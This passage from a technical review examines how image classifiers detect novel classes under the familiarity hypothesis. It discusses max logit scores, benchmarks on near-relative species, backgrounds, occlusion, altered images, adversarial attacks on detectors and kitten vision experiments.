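On textures, the max logit score did better in all 14 networks, with an average of 49% against 60%. It therefore measures something useful beyond uncertainty about the label. This fits the familiarity account, since a close-up of a surface lacks most parts of familiar objects. On ImageNet-OOD, where the change is mainly in class, the extra information did not help these two networks.

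### Images with several correct labels

Photographs with several correct labels are a good test of the rival accounts. A photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, for example, contains plenty of familiar features but leaves the choice of label uncertain. Such images should score high if the max logit measures the amount of familiar evidence, and low if it measures uncertainty about the label.

The prediction for max logit depends on how the features of two objects combine. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes with evenly spread weights, and an ordinary image of a known class gets a logit of 20 for that class. The table shows the scores in two cases, one where the features of the two objects add up and one where each set of features fires at half strength because the objects share the picture. The last row shows the score for a novel object that activates the features of one known class at half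 strength.

| Invented image | Max logit | Max softmax |
|---|---|---|
| One familiar object | 20.0 | 1.00 |
| Two familiar objects, features add up | 20.0 | 0.50 |
| Two familiar objects, each at half strength | 10.0 | 0.49 |
| Novel object, half strength for one class | 10.0 | 0.96 |

Max softmax ranks the novel object as more familiar than either picture of two known objects. Max logit ranks it correctly if the two objects' features add up, but cannot distinguish it from a picture where each known object's features appear at half strength. When the features add up, the max logit falls by half with three classes, as in the earlier example of a dog in a car, but by only 0.1% with 1,000 evenly spread classes.

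Li and colleagues ran the corresponding test on real images. They used human annotations to find the ImageNet images with several correct labels and scored them with five networks, including a very large one pretrained on internet images. Across a variety of scores, these images had significantly higher uncertainty than other known images. Logit-based scores separated the images with several correct labels from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

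For max softmax, both accounts predict this failure, because two good labels have to share the probability. Max logit is harder for the familiarity account to explain. Li and colleagues give the figure of around 0.6 for the logit-based scores as a group. If it holds for max logit, plenty of familiar features did not produce a clearly familiar score. This favours their account, that these scores confuse uncertainty about the label with novelty, over the simple idea that the max logit adds up familiar evidence.

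The figure gives weaker evidence about the cause. Two objects that share a picture may each activate their features more weakly, as in the third row of the table, which would lower the max logit. This would fit the familiarity hypothesis, even though nothing in the picture is novel. Comparing the two highest logits with those of single-label images would distinguish the explanations. If both stay near their usual level, only the probability is split, and max logit should do much better than max softmax on these images. If both fall, weak activation of familiar features does not distinguish a novel object from a crowded picture.

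## Novel classes that share features with known ones

If a low score means that familiar evidence is missing, a novel image that supplies this evidence should pass as known. This is the central prediction of the familiarity hypothesis. The max logit detector accepts an image whenever at least one known class $k$ satisfies

$$b_k + \sum_j w_{jk}\,z_j \;\ge\; \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. Nothing in this condition refers to what else the image contains. It also tolerates some missing evidence, because the threshold has to be low enough to accept poor photographs of known objects. In the three-feature example, an ordinary dog scores 6 and the threshold is 4. The detector therefore accepts any animal with a fur response of at least 2, which is a third less than a dog's.

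A novel object can reach the threshold because it is closely related to a known class, because its background counts as evidence for a known class, or because it consists of familiar parts in a new arrangement. A known object in the same picture can have the same effect, but in that case the evidence for a known class is genuine. To illustrate all three cases, suppose the dogs in the training photographs often stand on grass, so the network also has a lawn feature, with a weight of 1 for dog and −0.5 for car and plane.

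| Image | Fur | Wheel | Wing | Lawn | Max logit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | accept |
| Wolf | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.6 | accept |
| Teapot indoors | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | flag |
| Teapot on a lawn | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.3 | accept |
| Creature with a dog's parts rearranged | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | accept |

Only the first image shows a known class, but the detector flags only the teapot indoors. Researchers have studied near relatives in most detail, backgrounds less directly, and new arrangements hardly at all.

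### Dogs that look like cats

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' in a two-dimensional plot, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Cats were the only animals among the known classes, so any feature that separates animals from vehicles was enough to identify them.

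The low AUROC may partly reflect the choice of score. Dietterich and Guyer's Mahalanobis detector reached only 0.597 on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen novel classes, even though not all of these were as similar to a known class as dogs are to cats. The plot is more direct evidence of overlap, but it shows only two dimensions. Li and colleagues also give an example in which logit-based uncertainty scores for one known and one novel class overlapped completely, in a small network trained on some of the CIFAR-10 classes.

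### Novel species at seven distances

These examples involve a few hand-picked classes. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) instead varied the similarity between known and novel classes in steps. They built two benchmarks, together called iNat2021-OSR, from iNat2021, a collection of 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species of animals, plants and fungi. One benchmark has 745 bird species as its known classes, and the other has 1,501 insect species.

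They measure a novel species' distance from the known ones in hops, the number of steps up the taxonomic tree from the novel species to the smallest group that also contains a known species. With birds as the known classes, a mammal is five hops away and a beetle is six.

| Hops | Smallest group shared with a known species | Novel species, bird benchmark | Novel species, insect benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
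| 1 | genus | 297 | 505 |
| 2 | family | 180 | 333 |
| 3 | order | 170 | 99 |
| 4 | class (birds or insects) | 94 | 88 |
| 5 | phylum | 930 | 226 |
| 6 | kingdom (animals) | 2,972 | 2,636 |
| 7 | none (plants and fungi) | 4,607 | 4,587 |

Lang and colleagues trained every network from scratch, because ImageNet has 269 classes of wild animals that may overlap with the species in iNat2021.

For novel species one hop from the known ones, the max logit score had an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. Detection improved with distance up to six hops. The familiarity hypothesis predicts this trend because more distant species share fewer features with the known ones. The classifier's accuracy is the same at every distance, so it cannot explain the trend.

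The max logit score also did better than two alternatives at every distance up to six hops. One measured how much five separately trained networks disagreed, and the other used the distance to the nearest training image after dividing each feature vector by its length. At one hop, with five networks for every method, the AUROCs on birds were 0.701 for max logit, 0.670 for disagreement and 0.641 for distance. On insects they were 0.780, 0.746 and 0.726. Dietterich and Guyer's explanation of the max logit score predicts the most trouble at one hop, and although the score was the best of the three there, it still performed poorly.

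Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for a network's tendency to mistake novel classes, with high confidence, for known classes they closely resemble. In transfer learning, where engineers adapt a trained network to new classes, shared features instead make the task easier.

The supplement to *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* shows eight of the worst cases, photographs of novel birds one hop away that had the highest max logits. The network gave five of them a top probability of at least 0.92, including two at 1.00. In each case it chose a known species from the same genus, and a non-expert would struggle to see the difference. Two other birds got top probabilities of only 0.63 and 0.64 despite their very high logits, so another known species must also have had a high logit. The max softmax score would have ranked these two as less familiar, but the max logit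 score does not depend on the second species' logit.

The labels used in training also affect novelty detection. Lang and colleagues trained some networks to recognise only a bird's genus, family or order, then tested each on novel groups at its own level, such as novel families for the network trained on families. The AUROCs were 0.760 for genus, 0.774 for family and 0.732 for order, and networks trained on species did better on all three tests. One explanation is that telling species apart requires more specific features, which a bird from a novel family is less likely to have. Lang and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to higher accuracy on the known classes. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the networks trained on species were also more accurate when graded on the broader groups.

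### Training a network to ignore what relatives share

If shared features cause the trap, removing them should help. Lang and colleagues tried this with a method they call hierarchy-adversarial training. Alongside the species classifier, they attach extra classifiers that predict the genus, the family and the broader groups from the same features $z$. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{species}} - \lambda \sum_t L_t$$

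where $L_t$ is the error of the extra classifier for level $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training adjusts each extra classifier to reduce its own error, but it adjusts the backbone to increase that error. To do both at once, Lang and colleagues reverse the sign of the learning signal where it passes from the extra classifiers into the backbone. The backbone is therefore rewarded for features that identify a species and penalised for features that identify its genus or family. A feature for a beak shape common to a whole genus becomes costly, while one for a marking found in a single species does not.

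For comparison, they trained networks without the reversal, so the extra classifiers encouraged features shared within a group. They call this hierarchy-supportive training. The table shows results for single networks with the max logit score and novel species at one hop, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Birds, accuracy | Birds, AUROC | Insects, accuracy | Insects, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
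| Species labels only | 67.4% | 0.680 | 82.9% | 0.753 |
| Hierarchy-supportive | 66.6% | 0.693 | 82.3% | 0.766 |
| Hierarchy-adversarial | 67.6% | 0.699 | 82.7% | 0.766 |

Hierarchy-adversarial training improved the AUROC by 0.019 for birds and 0.013 for insects. But hierarchy-supportive training, which pushes the features in the opposite direction, improved it by 0.013 for both. The 0.006 difference for birds is small, since the standard deviation between runs was 0.003 to 0.005. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the extra training signal rather than from removing shared features.

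Other measurements support the intended mechanism more clearly. Lang and colleagues compared the average features of novel and known species and found that adversarial training moved novel birds away from their closest known relatives, while supportive training moved them closer. The distance score also gained more than the max logit. With five networks, the distance score's AUROC on birds rose from 0.641 to 0.678 after adversarial training and to 0.656 after supportive training.

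The adversarial network also gave all eight misclassified birds in the supplement lower top probabilities than the original network did, for example 0.77 instead of 0.98. This is weak evidence, because the birds were chosen for their very high scores in the original network. A different network would probably be less confident about them however it was trained, and the supportive network was also less confident about seven of the eight.

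At the strength used in the table, adversarial training had almost no effect on accuracy. With a stronger penalty, detection at one hop improved further while accuracy on the known birds fell, and beyond a certain strength detection got worse as well. Over part of this range, a less accurate classifier was better at detecting novelty, contrary to the link that Vaze and colleagues found. Adversarial training also consistently reduced detection of distant species. Under the familiarity hypothesis, a possible reason is that training suppresses features common to all birds, so the detector can no longer use their absence to tell that a mammal is not a bird.

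### Recent results on closely related classes

The most widely used test of near-novel classes is the Semantic Shift Benchmark of Vaze and colleagues, which uses photo collections of birds, cars and aircraft. In each collection, they divided the novel classes into easy and hard groups by how many labelled attributes each class shares with the known classes. *SpHOR* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2025) reports some of the more recent results on this benchmark.

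They explain the trap much as Lang and colleagues do, arguing that a network which relies on attributes shared by several classes, such as texture or background, maps unseen classes close to known ones. Their method, SpHOR, first trains the backbone so that the features of each class point in their own direction, with a penalty that keeps the directions of different classes at right angles. It then trains an ordinary classifier on these features. The table compares SpHOR's AUROC with that of a carefully trained standard classifier. Both use the max logit score and networks pretrained on ImageNet.

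| Collection | Novel classes | Standard classifier | SpHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | easy | 0.862 | 0.917 |
| Birds | hard | 0.780 | 0.833 |
| Cars | easy | 0.873 | 0.941 |
| Cars | hard | 0.824 | 0.831 |
| Aircraft | easy | 0.873 | 0.915 |
| Aircraft | hard | 0.753 | 0.811 |

SpHOR did better than the standard classifier in every row, but its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.11 lower on the hard classes than on the easy ones. It also classified the known classes more accurately, by 2.5 percentage points for birds and 9.3 for aircraft, so the accuracy account predicts these gains too. Pretraining probably helps both methods, because ImageNet contains many birds and vehicles. When Bahavan and colleagues trained on the bird collection from scratch, AUROC on the hard classes fell to 0.637 for the standard classifier and 0.775 for SpHOR.

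The penalty that keeps class directions at right angles is the part of SpHOR aimed most directly at shared features, but it contributed little. With pretrained networks, SpHOR did slightly better on the hard classes of all three collections without it. With networks trained from scratch, the penalty clearly helped on hard birds, made almost no difference on hard cars and lowered the result on hard aircraft. Most of the gain therefore came from other parts of the method. For example, removing both label smoothing and Mixup from feature training lowered the average AUROC on hard classes from 0.832 to 0.794.

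Bahavan and colleagues also measured how the features of near relatives differ from those of known classes. For each novel image $u$ in the test set $D_u$, they find the known image $v$ whose features point in the most similar direction, and average the similarity over all novel images:

$$AS = \frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{u\in D_u}\max_{v\in D_k}\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $D_k$ is the set of known test images, and a value near 1 means that almost every novel image has a known counterpart whose features point in the same direction. They also measure the AUROC of the feature norm alone for separating known from novel images.

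| Training of the features | Birds, similarity | Birds, norm AUROC | Aircraft, similarity | Aircraft, norm AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 0.687 | 0.713 | 0.750 | 0.711 |
| Mixup only | 0.634 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.558 |
| Label smoothing only | 0.746 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 0.829 |
| Both | 0.712 | 0.787 | 0.720 | 0.850 |

Label smoothing brought the features of novel images closer in direction to those of known images, which should make the trap worse, but it also made the norms easier to tell apart. Mixup did the reverse. Its effect on the norm fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that Mixup lowers the largest activations. With both techniques, the norm alone had an AUROC of 0.787 for birds, 0.850 for aircraft and 0.904 for cars.

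Many novel birds and aircraft therefore activated a pattern of features similar to that of a known class, but less strongly. This is an example of premise 2, and it explains why the detector still detects some novel classes that resemble known ones. It is unclear how far this applies to the novel classes closest to known ones, because Bahavan and colleagues give one figure per collection rather than separate figures for easy and hard classes.

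### Familiar backgrounds

In iNat2021-OSR, detection improved with distance up to six hops and then got worse. Plants and fungi, at seven hops, are the species least related to birds and insects, yet they were harder to detect than animals from other groups. Lang and colleagues tentatively suggest that plants often appeared behind the birds and insects in the training photographs. Leaves and branches could then raise the score even when a photograph contains no animal.

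At seven hops, disagreement between networks was a better sign of novelty than the max logit. This fits the foliage explanation, because foliage could count as evidence for many species at once, leading different networks to favour different ones. The distance score also worked better at seven hops when it kept the lengths of the feature vectors, so length helped to distinguish plants from the known animals. This suggests that plants did not activate the features as strongly as a bird on a branch does. Lang and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, for example by removing the foliage from the training photographs.

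Other studies show signs of the same effect. In the study by Choi and colleagues, the sea counted as evidence for dolphins. The network of Oh and colleagues classified wild organisms as plant pots, which may be another example, because photographs of pots usually show plants too.

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to remove this kind of evidence. They noticed that images from outside datasets often share backgrounds with known images, such as the branches behind birds. Ye and colleagues apply the classifier to the feature vector at each position separately, before the averaging that produces $z$, and treat a position as background if the correct class gets a probability below a small cut-off, 0.01 for ImageNet. They then fine-tune the network with an added penalty on long background vectors:

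$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z_p\in S}\max\big(\|z_p\|-\mu,\;0\big)$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual training loss, $S$ is the set of background vectors and $\mu$ is the length above which the penalty applies.

This also shortened the feature vectors of novel images from four outside datasets, none of which the network had seen in training, when the known data were 100 ImageNet classes. So part of the response to a novel image comes from patterns that also occur in the backgrounds of known images. Ye and colleagues also report better detection than earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

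Their definition of background is loose, however. If a position on a dog's flank does not identify the dog, the method would treat it as background too. Their outside datasets contain scenes, textures and plants, so the experiments do not test how the method handles a novel object on a familiar background. Testing this would require photographs of the same object against several backgrounds.

One result suggests that backgrounds do not always matter much. In the network Dietterich and Guyer tested, photographs with blurred objects and sharp, familiar backgrounds scored hardly higher than photographs of novel objects. The background's effect probably depends on how closely background and class go together in the training data, as they do for dolphins and the sea.

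### New arrangements of familiar parts

Near relatives and backgrounds raise the score by adding familiar evidence. A new arrangement of familiar parts can pass for a different reason, which is that the logit is a sum. It contains no term such as $z_{\text{ear}} \times z_{\text{tail}}$, so the final layer cannot give credit for two parts being in the right relation to each other. In many networks, averaging over positions also discards the location of each part. If $h_j(p)$ is the response of feature $j$ at position $p$, and there are $P$ positions, then

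$$\ell_k = b_k + \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \sum_j w_{jk}\,h_j(p)$$

Moving the responses to other positions changes the order of the terms but not their sum. A creature with a dog's legs on its back and a dog's ears on its tail would then get the same logits as a dog. Its energy score, Mahalanobis score and feature norm would also match the dog's, because they depend only on the averaged features $z$.

This conclusion holds only if each local response stays the same when the part moves. In a deep network, the response at one position depends on a wide area around it, so a feature can respond to an ear next to an eye, and moving the ear would weaken that response. Whether a network learns such features depends on its training. A classifier that has to tell a handwritten 6 from a 9 must represent arrangement, because they have almost the same parts. If no two known classes differ in this way, the training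 loss may do little to make the network represent arrangement.

A dog with wings, which combines parts from different classes, has a max logit of 3 in the toy network, like the dog in a car, so the detector flags it. But a foreign part matters less as the number of classes grows. With ten classes and evenly spread weights, the winged dog scores 5.3, well above the threshold of 4, so the detector misses it. A detector using the max softmax score would still flag it, because dog and plane tie, but would miss the rearranged dog, whose parts all support the same class.

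None of the experiments on the familiarity hypothesis discussed here directly tests novel classes that have familiar features in a new arrangement. Dietterich and Guyer tested three predictions, none about arrangement. Yu and colleagues came closest, by shuffling the tiles of images. Shuffling changed the norms in some blocks of layers, but they did not measure how often a detector accepts shuffled images. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between tiles, which may themselves affect the features. iNat2021-OSR does not isolate arrangement either, because related bird species can differ in colour, markings and proportions.

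There is better evidence for a simpler failure, in which one familiar pattern is enough to make a detector treat an image as known, even without the rest of the object. Li and colleagues tested several logit-based scores on the "Striped" class of the Textures dataset. All of them performed about as well as guessing, and the network's confidence was as high on the striped images as on images of known classes.

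Averaging over positions may explain this. If stripes contribute 10 to the zebra logit at every position where they appear, and nothing else in the image contributes, a zebra that fills 40% of a photograph gets a logit of 4, while a close-up of striped cloth gets 10. The cloth has no legs or head, but its stripes cover more of the image. Li and colleagues don't report which known classes the stripes activated, so this explanation is untested.

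"Striped" was also chosen to illustrate a failure, and the max logit score did better on Textures as a whole. The familiarity hypothesis can fit both results if most surfaces lack the patterns that identify known objects and a few consist entirely of those patterns.

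## Occluded objects, mixed scenes and altered images

A detector that relies on familiar features can also make errors when the classes involved look nothing alike. Something in the scene may hide a known object's features, or a known object beside a novel one may supply familiar features. The table shows both errors in the three-feature network, where the threshold is 4 and the features of two objects in one picture are added together.

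| Image | Fur | Wheel | Wing | Max logit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in full view | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | accept |
| Dog half hidden by a wall | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | flag |
| Dog half hidden by a car | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 | accept, as a car |
| Teapot alone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | flag |
| Teapot next to a dog | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 | accept, as a dog |

### Hidden features

Dietterich and Guyer's second prediction is that covering a known object will make a detector wrongly flag it as novel. They tested this with their photographs of blurred objects on sharp backgrounds, treating the blur as an extreme form of occlusion. AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540, so the detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The 95% confidence intervals (0.642 to 0.700 and 0.509 to 0.571) do not overlap.

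Blur is a rough substitute for real occlusion. It removes texture from the whole object but leaves the outline, whereas a fence or a branch hides part of the object, breaks its outline and leaves the rest sharp. The experiment compares only two conditions, so it doesn't show how quickly the score falls as more of the object is hidden. It also leaves out the occluding object. In the table, the dog behind the wall is a false novelty, but the dog behind the car isn't flagged as novel because the car adds familiar features.

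The blur may also lower the score by itself. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, gave heavily blurred photographs to networks with random weights, which had learned no familiar features. The usual scores still tended to rank the blurred photographs as novel. Yang and colleagues blurred whole images, not single objects, so the size of this effect in Dietterich and Guyer's test is unknown.

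AUROC fell, as the familiarity hypothesis predicted, but this does little to distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. Classifiers are also less accurate and less certain of the label when an object is obscured, so the rival accounts predict the fall too.

### A familiar object next to a novel one

Dietterich and Guyer also predict that the detector will miss a novel object if a known one is in the same picture. If the features of the two objects add up, the logit of the known object's class $k$ is

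$$\ell_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{jk}\,z_j^{\text{known}} + \sum_j w_{jk}\,z_j^{\text{novel}}$$

The known object contributes its full score, and the novel object can lower that score only by activating features that count against class $k$. The teapot activates all the features weakly, so it raises the dog's score from 6 to 6.3.

The result is no better if the dog and the teapot each count for half of the picture. The picture then scores 3.15, and the detector flags it. But a dog next to a blank wall scores 3, so the detector flags the picture because the dog fills so little of it, not because of the teapot.

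Dietterich and Guyer did not test mixed scenes. They removed every PASCAL VOC photograph that contained more than one object, and ignored people and chairs because these often appear with other things. For mixed scenes, they suggest first running an object detector, which draws a box around each object, and then scoring each box separately.

Ge, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Building One-class Detector for Anything*, came closest to a direct test. They used CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to measure how well an image matches a piece of text. The known category was dogs in one task and birds in another, and everything else counted as novel. They tried to pick out ImageNet photographs that contained both known and novel objects, first by scoring the whole image and then by scoring each box. With boxes, the final score was the highest box score minus the lowest. The table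 gives some of the AUROCs. "Label difference" is the best match among the novel labels minus the best match among the known ones.

| Score | Dogs only or mixed | No dogs or mixed | Birds only or mixed | No birds or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max softmax, whole image | 0.491 | 0.513 | 0.487 | 0.479 |
| Label difference, whole image | 0.579 | 0.519 | 0.489 | 0.464 |
| Label difference, box by box | 0.686 | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.846 |

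Scoring the boxes helped a great deal, as Dietterich and Guyer would expect, but the whole-image scores only partly fit their account. As it predicts, these scores did not separate images of a dog alone from images of a dog with something else. They also did not separate the mixed images from images with no dog, although the dog should make the mixed images look more familiar.

The test also differs from the predicted case because CLIP is not a classifier trained on a fixed list of classes. In addition, the "novel" objects were hardly novel, since Ge and colleagues gave both CLIP and the object detector a list of names for common non-dogs. The mixed-scene failure remains a prediction for the max logit of an ordinary classifier.

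Max softmax can miss a novel object when a familiar one is also in the picture. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. The flying fox, a large bat, is not among ImageNet's classes. A vision transformer classified the picture as an orange with enough confidence to accept it. A ResNet-50, a weaker network, classified it as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it flagged the picture as novel.

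Bitterwolf and colleagues consider the transformer's answer correct because they define an image as out of distribution only if it contains no known object, even in the background. Accepting the image is therefore a success on a benchmark that follows this definition, but someone looking for new animals would consider it a missed novelty.

The definition matters because known objects are common in supposedly novel test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of several datasets. They found known objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, a collection of scenes, and in 41.6% of the images from the harder of Vaze and colleagues' two ImageNet test sets. When they removed images with known objects from Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with max softmax and 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score.

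Many of the removed images show a known class under another name, so the check does not isolate the mixed-scene effect. Species contains many fungi, for example, and ImageNet has a class for mushrooms. Bitterwolf and colleagues also note that the "Striped" photographs in Textures often show the stripes of a zebra, which is an ImageNet class. Some of the "Striped" photographs that logit-based scores failed to flag may therefore have been accepted correctly.

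Scoring objects one by one also shows which region of an image is anomalous, and *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a system can handle an unfamiliar object more safely with this information. But it is difficult to get a box around a novel object. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), object detectors learn during training to locate the known classes and ignore all other objects along with the background. A novel object may therefore get no box, which leaves nothing to score, or a box labeled as a known class, whose score is subject to the same familiarity problem. Scoring by object needs a detector that can find objects without recognizing them. Dietterich and Guyer's suggestion of searching for unexplained regions of an image is one attempt at this.

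### Known objects that look different

If dogs are a known class, the familiarity hypothesis predicts low scores for a pencil sketch of a dog, which lacks fur, and for a photograph of a dog through fog, which shows the fur only faintly. As with the car at night, researchers disagree on whether flagging such images is a mistake. *COOkeD* (2025) counts altered images of known classes as known, while Karmacharya and colleagues include corrupted photographs and artistic renditions among the images a detector should flag. Under a third convention, failure detection, the detector should accept whatever the classifier labels correctly and flag the rest, regardless of the image's source.

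Yang and colleagues built the ImageNet-OOD dataset to separate a change of class from a change of style. Its 31,807 images in 637 classes come from ImageNet-21K, so the novel images look much like the known ones. They removed classes that contain a known class or fall within one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed classes that people can't reliably tell from a known one, such as viola, which resembles violin. Finally, they removed all organisms because their label hierarchy is inconsistent, so the dataset doesn't test whether a detector confuses similar animals such as wolves and dogs.

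They then tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs for five of the scores. The novel images come from ImageNet-OOD in every column, and only the known images change.

| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Art, toys and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max softmax | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Max logit | 0.805 | 0.523 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
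| Energy | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| ReAct | 0.634 | 0.414 | 0.350 | 0.369 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |

On sketches and renditions, all nine scores were below 0.5, so a sketch of a known object was usually rated more novel than a photograph of a novel one. The newer scores did worse than max softmax in almost every such comparison.

The classifier mislabels some of these altered images, and flagging those is useful. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at the images that the network classified correctly. They set each threshold to flag 75% of the novel images and measured the percentage of correctly classified known images that the detector also flagged.

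| Score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max softmax | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| Max logit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0 | 91.7 | 80.2 |

The max logit thus raised a false alarm on more than half of the altered images that the classifier got right.

Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. Before the change, the classifier was almost 100% confident, and by energy score the image ranked as more familiar than 99% of the novel images. Afterwards, the confidence was still 98%, higher than for 95.3% of the novel images, but by energy score the image ranked as more familiar than only 83.7% of them. One would expect this if zooming weakens the familiar features, so that the ostrich logit falls but stays well above the others.

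Yang and colleagues also checked whether renditions are easy to detect only because they look less like ImageNet photographs. They measured the distance from each image to its nearest ImageNet photograph in the features of a separate network that had not been trained on ImageNet or on labels. At the same distance, the energy score and ReAct detected renditions better than novel classes. For max softmax, the difference was not statistically significant. Networks with random weights tended to rank renditions as familiar, whereas trained networks did the reverse. The trained networks' low scores for renditions therefore probably come from what they learned in training.

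The max logit's advantage over max softmax was also smaller on ImageNet-OOD. Its AUROC was 0.033 higher when the novel images came from OpenImage-O, a dataset gathered from a different source, but only 0.007 higher on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine scores beat max softmax by more than 0.009. Some of the gain on OpenImage-O may therefore have come from differences in the style of the pictures.

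The small gain that remains comes only from known objects that the classifier gets wrong, which the max logit is better at accepting. Yang and colleagues split the known photographs by whether the classifier had labelled them correctly and computed an AUROC for each group against the novel photographs. For correctly labelled photographs, max softmax reached 0.869 and the max logit 0.863. For wrongly labelled ones, the figures were 0.547 and 0.618. Accepting mislabelled photographs is a defect in failure detection, but it modestly supports the familiarity hypothesis, since the network can still mislabel a photograph that contains plenty of familiar features.

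Yang and colleagues compared altered known images with unaltered novel ones, which makes the task harder because a sketch of a dog is scored against a photograph of a novel object, never against a sketch of one. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) identifies this gap in existing benchmarks and proposes ImageNet-FS-X, in which the known and novel images have matching styles. If style lowers all scores equally, known images could still rank above novel ones in such a test, but a threshold set on ordinary photographs would be too high.

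Later work found the same basic difficulty. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025) tested detectors on remote sensing images. Average performance fell by about 20 to 30% when the known images had a resampling bias and by about 30 to 40% when they came from a different imaging modality, and the detectors often flagged known images as novel. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test of several methods that adjust the activations before scoring, with altered images among the known ones. Most of these methods, including the paper's own, did about equally well.

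*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that a detector that compares the components of an image does well at distinguishing altered known images from unaltered novel ones. The full version processes only about one image per second, compared with 89 for a simple baseline. A faster variant nearly matches the baseline's speed but performs slightly worse than the full version.

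Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the trouble to using a single number. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, several kinds of score separated known images from altered and novel ones quite well, but the scores of altered and novel images overlapped heavily. Mirrored images of known classes scored closer to ordinary images than butterflies and handwritten digits did. Yang and colleagues found the opposite order with sketches, so the order seems to depend on how strong the alteration is and how distant the novel class is.

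They also prove that for almost any single score there are two different distributions of images that produce the same scores. In the three-feature network, a dog half hidden by a wall and an unknown animal with half a dog's fur response both score 3, so the max logit couldn't distinguish a set of such dogs from a set of such animals. The proof shows that such pairs of distributions exist, but not that altered and novel images form one in practice. They propose recording several measurements of each image instead of one. These can't distinguish the dog from the unknown animal if they all come from $z$, because the two have identical features.

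### Deliberate interference

Dietterich and Guyer predicted that an attacker could very easily raise a novel image's score and so hide it from the detector. They thought it might also be possible to lower a known image's score. The score is the largest logit, so one high logit is enough to hide a novel image, but a known image looks novel only if every logit is low.

*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the max logit. Scores were indeed easier to raise than to lower. When the attacker knew which images were novel, the ranking of known and novel images reversed almost completely. Without that knowledge, the attacker had to treat all images alike. Raising every score then left the ranking largely intact, because the scores of known images rose too. Lowering every score did more damage, because the scores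 of known images tended to fall further than those of novel ones. The study covers only one dataset, TinyImageNet, and one small convolutional network, so larger networks may behave differently.

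## Whether a network can represent what it was not trained on

Premise 4 is that nothing in the network encodes an object's novelty. Dietterich and Guyer suggest that detectors inherently rely on familiarity because the network learns its features from images that include no novel classes. If they are right, a better score would not let an ordinary classifier detect novel features such as spouts and lids.

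### Kittens raised among stripes

Dietterich and Guyer support the idea with an analogy from neuroscience. In 1970, Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper described kittens raised to the age of five months seeing only vertical or only horizontal stripes. The cats became almost blind to lines perpendicular to those stripes. When someone shook a vertical rod in front of two kittens, the one raised with vertical stripes ran to it and played, while the other ignored it. The reverse happened with a horizontal rod. The two cats whose brains the researchers studied had no cells in the visual cortex that responded to the missing orientation. Dietterich and Guyer wonder whether deep networks, too, can detect only the kinds of variation present in their training data.

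*Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* reviews the conflicting evidence on this effect. Some early studies found no cells for the missing orientations, and others found no effect. Later studies found a partial effect, in which more cells than usual preferred the experienced orientation and selectivity for the others was weaker.

*Physiological consequences for the cat's visual cortex* (1978) reports brain recordings from nine cats whose early vision was restricted with goggles. The researchers made the recordings without knowing what each cat had seen. In cats that saw the same orientation with both eyes, a much smaller share of cells were selective for orientation, and those cells tended to prefer the orientation the cat had seen. This fits the idea that experience maintains a selectivity that cats are born with, though the study couldn't rule out that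 some cells also change their preference. Later imaging of larger areas of cortex showed that in kittens reared with stripes of one orientation, the cortex still responded to every orientation, but up to twice as much of its surface was devoted to the experienced orientation as to the one at right angles.

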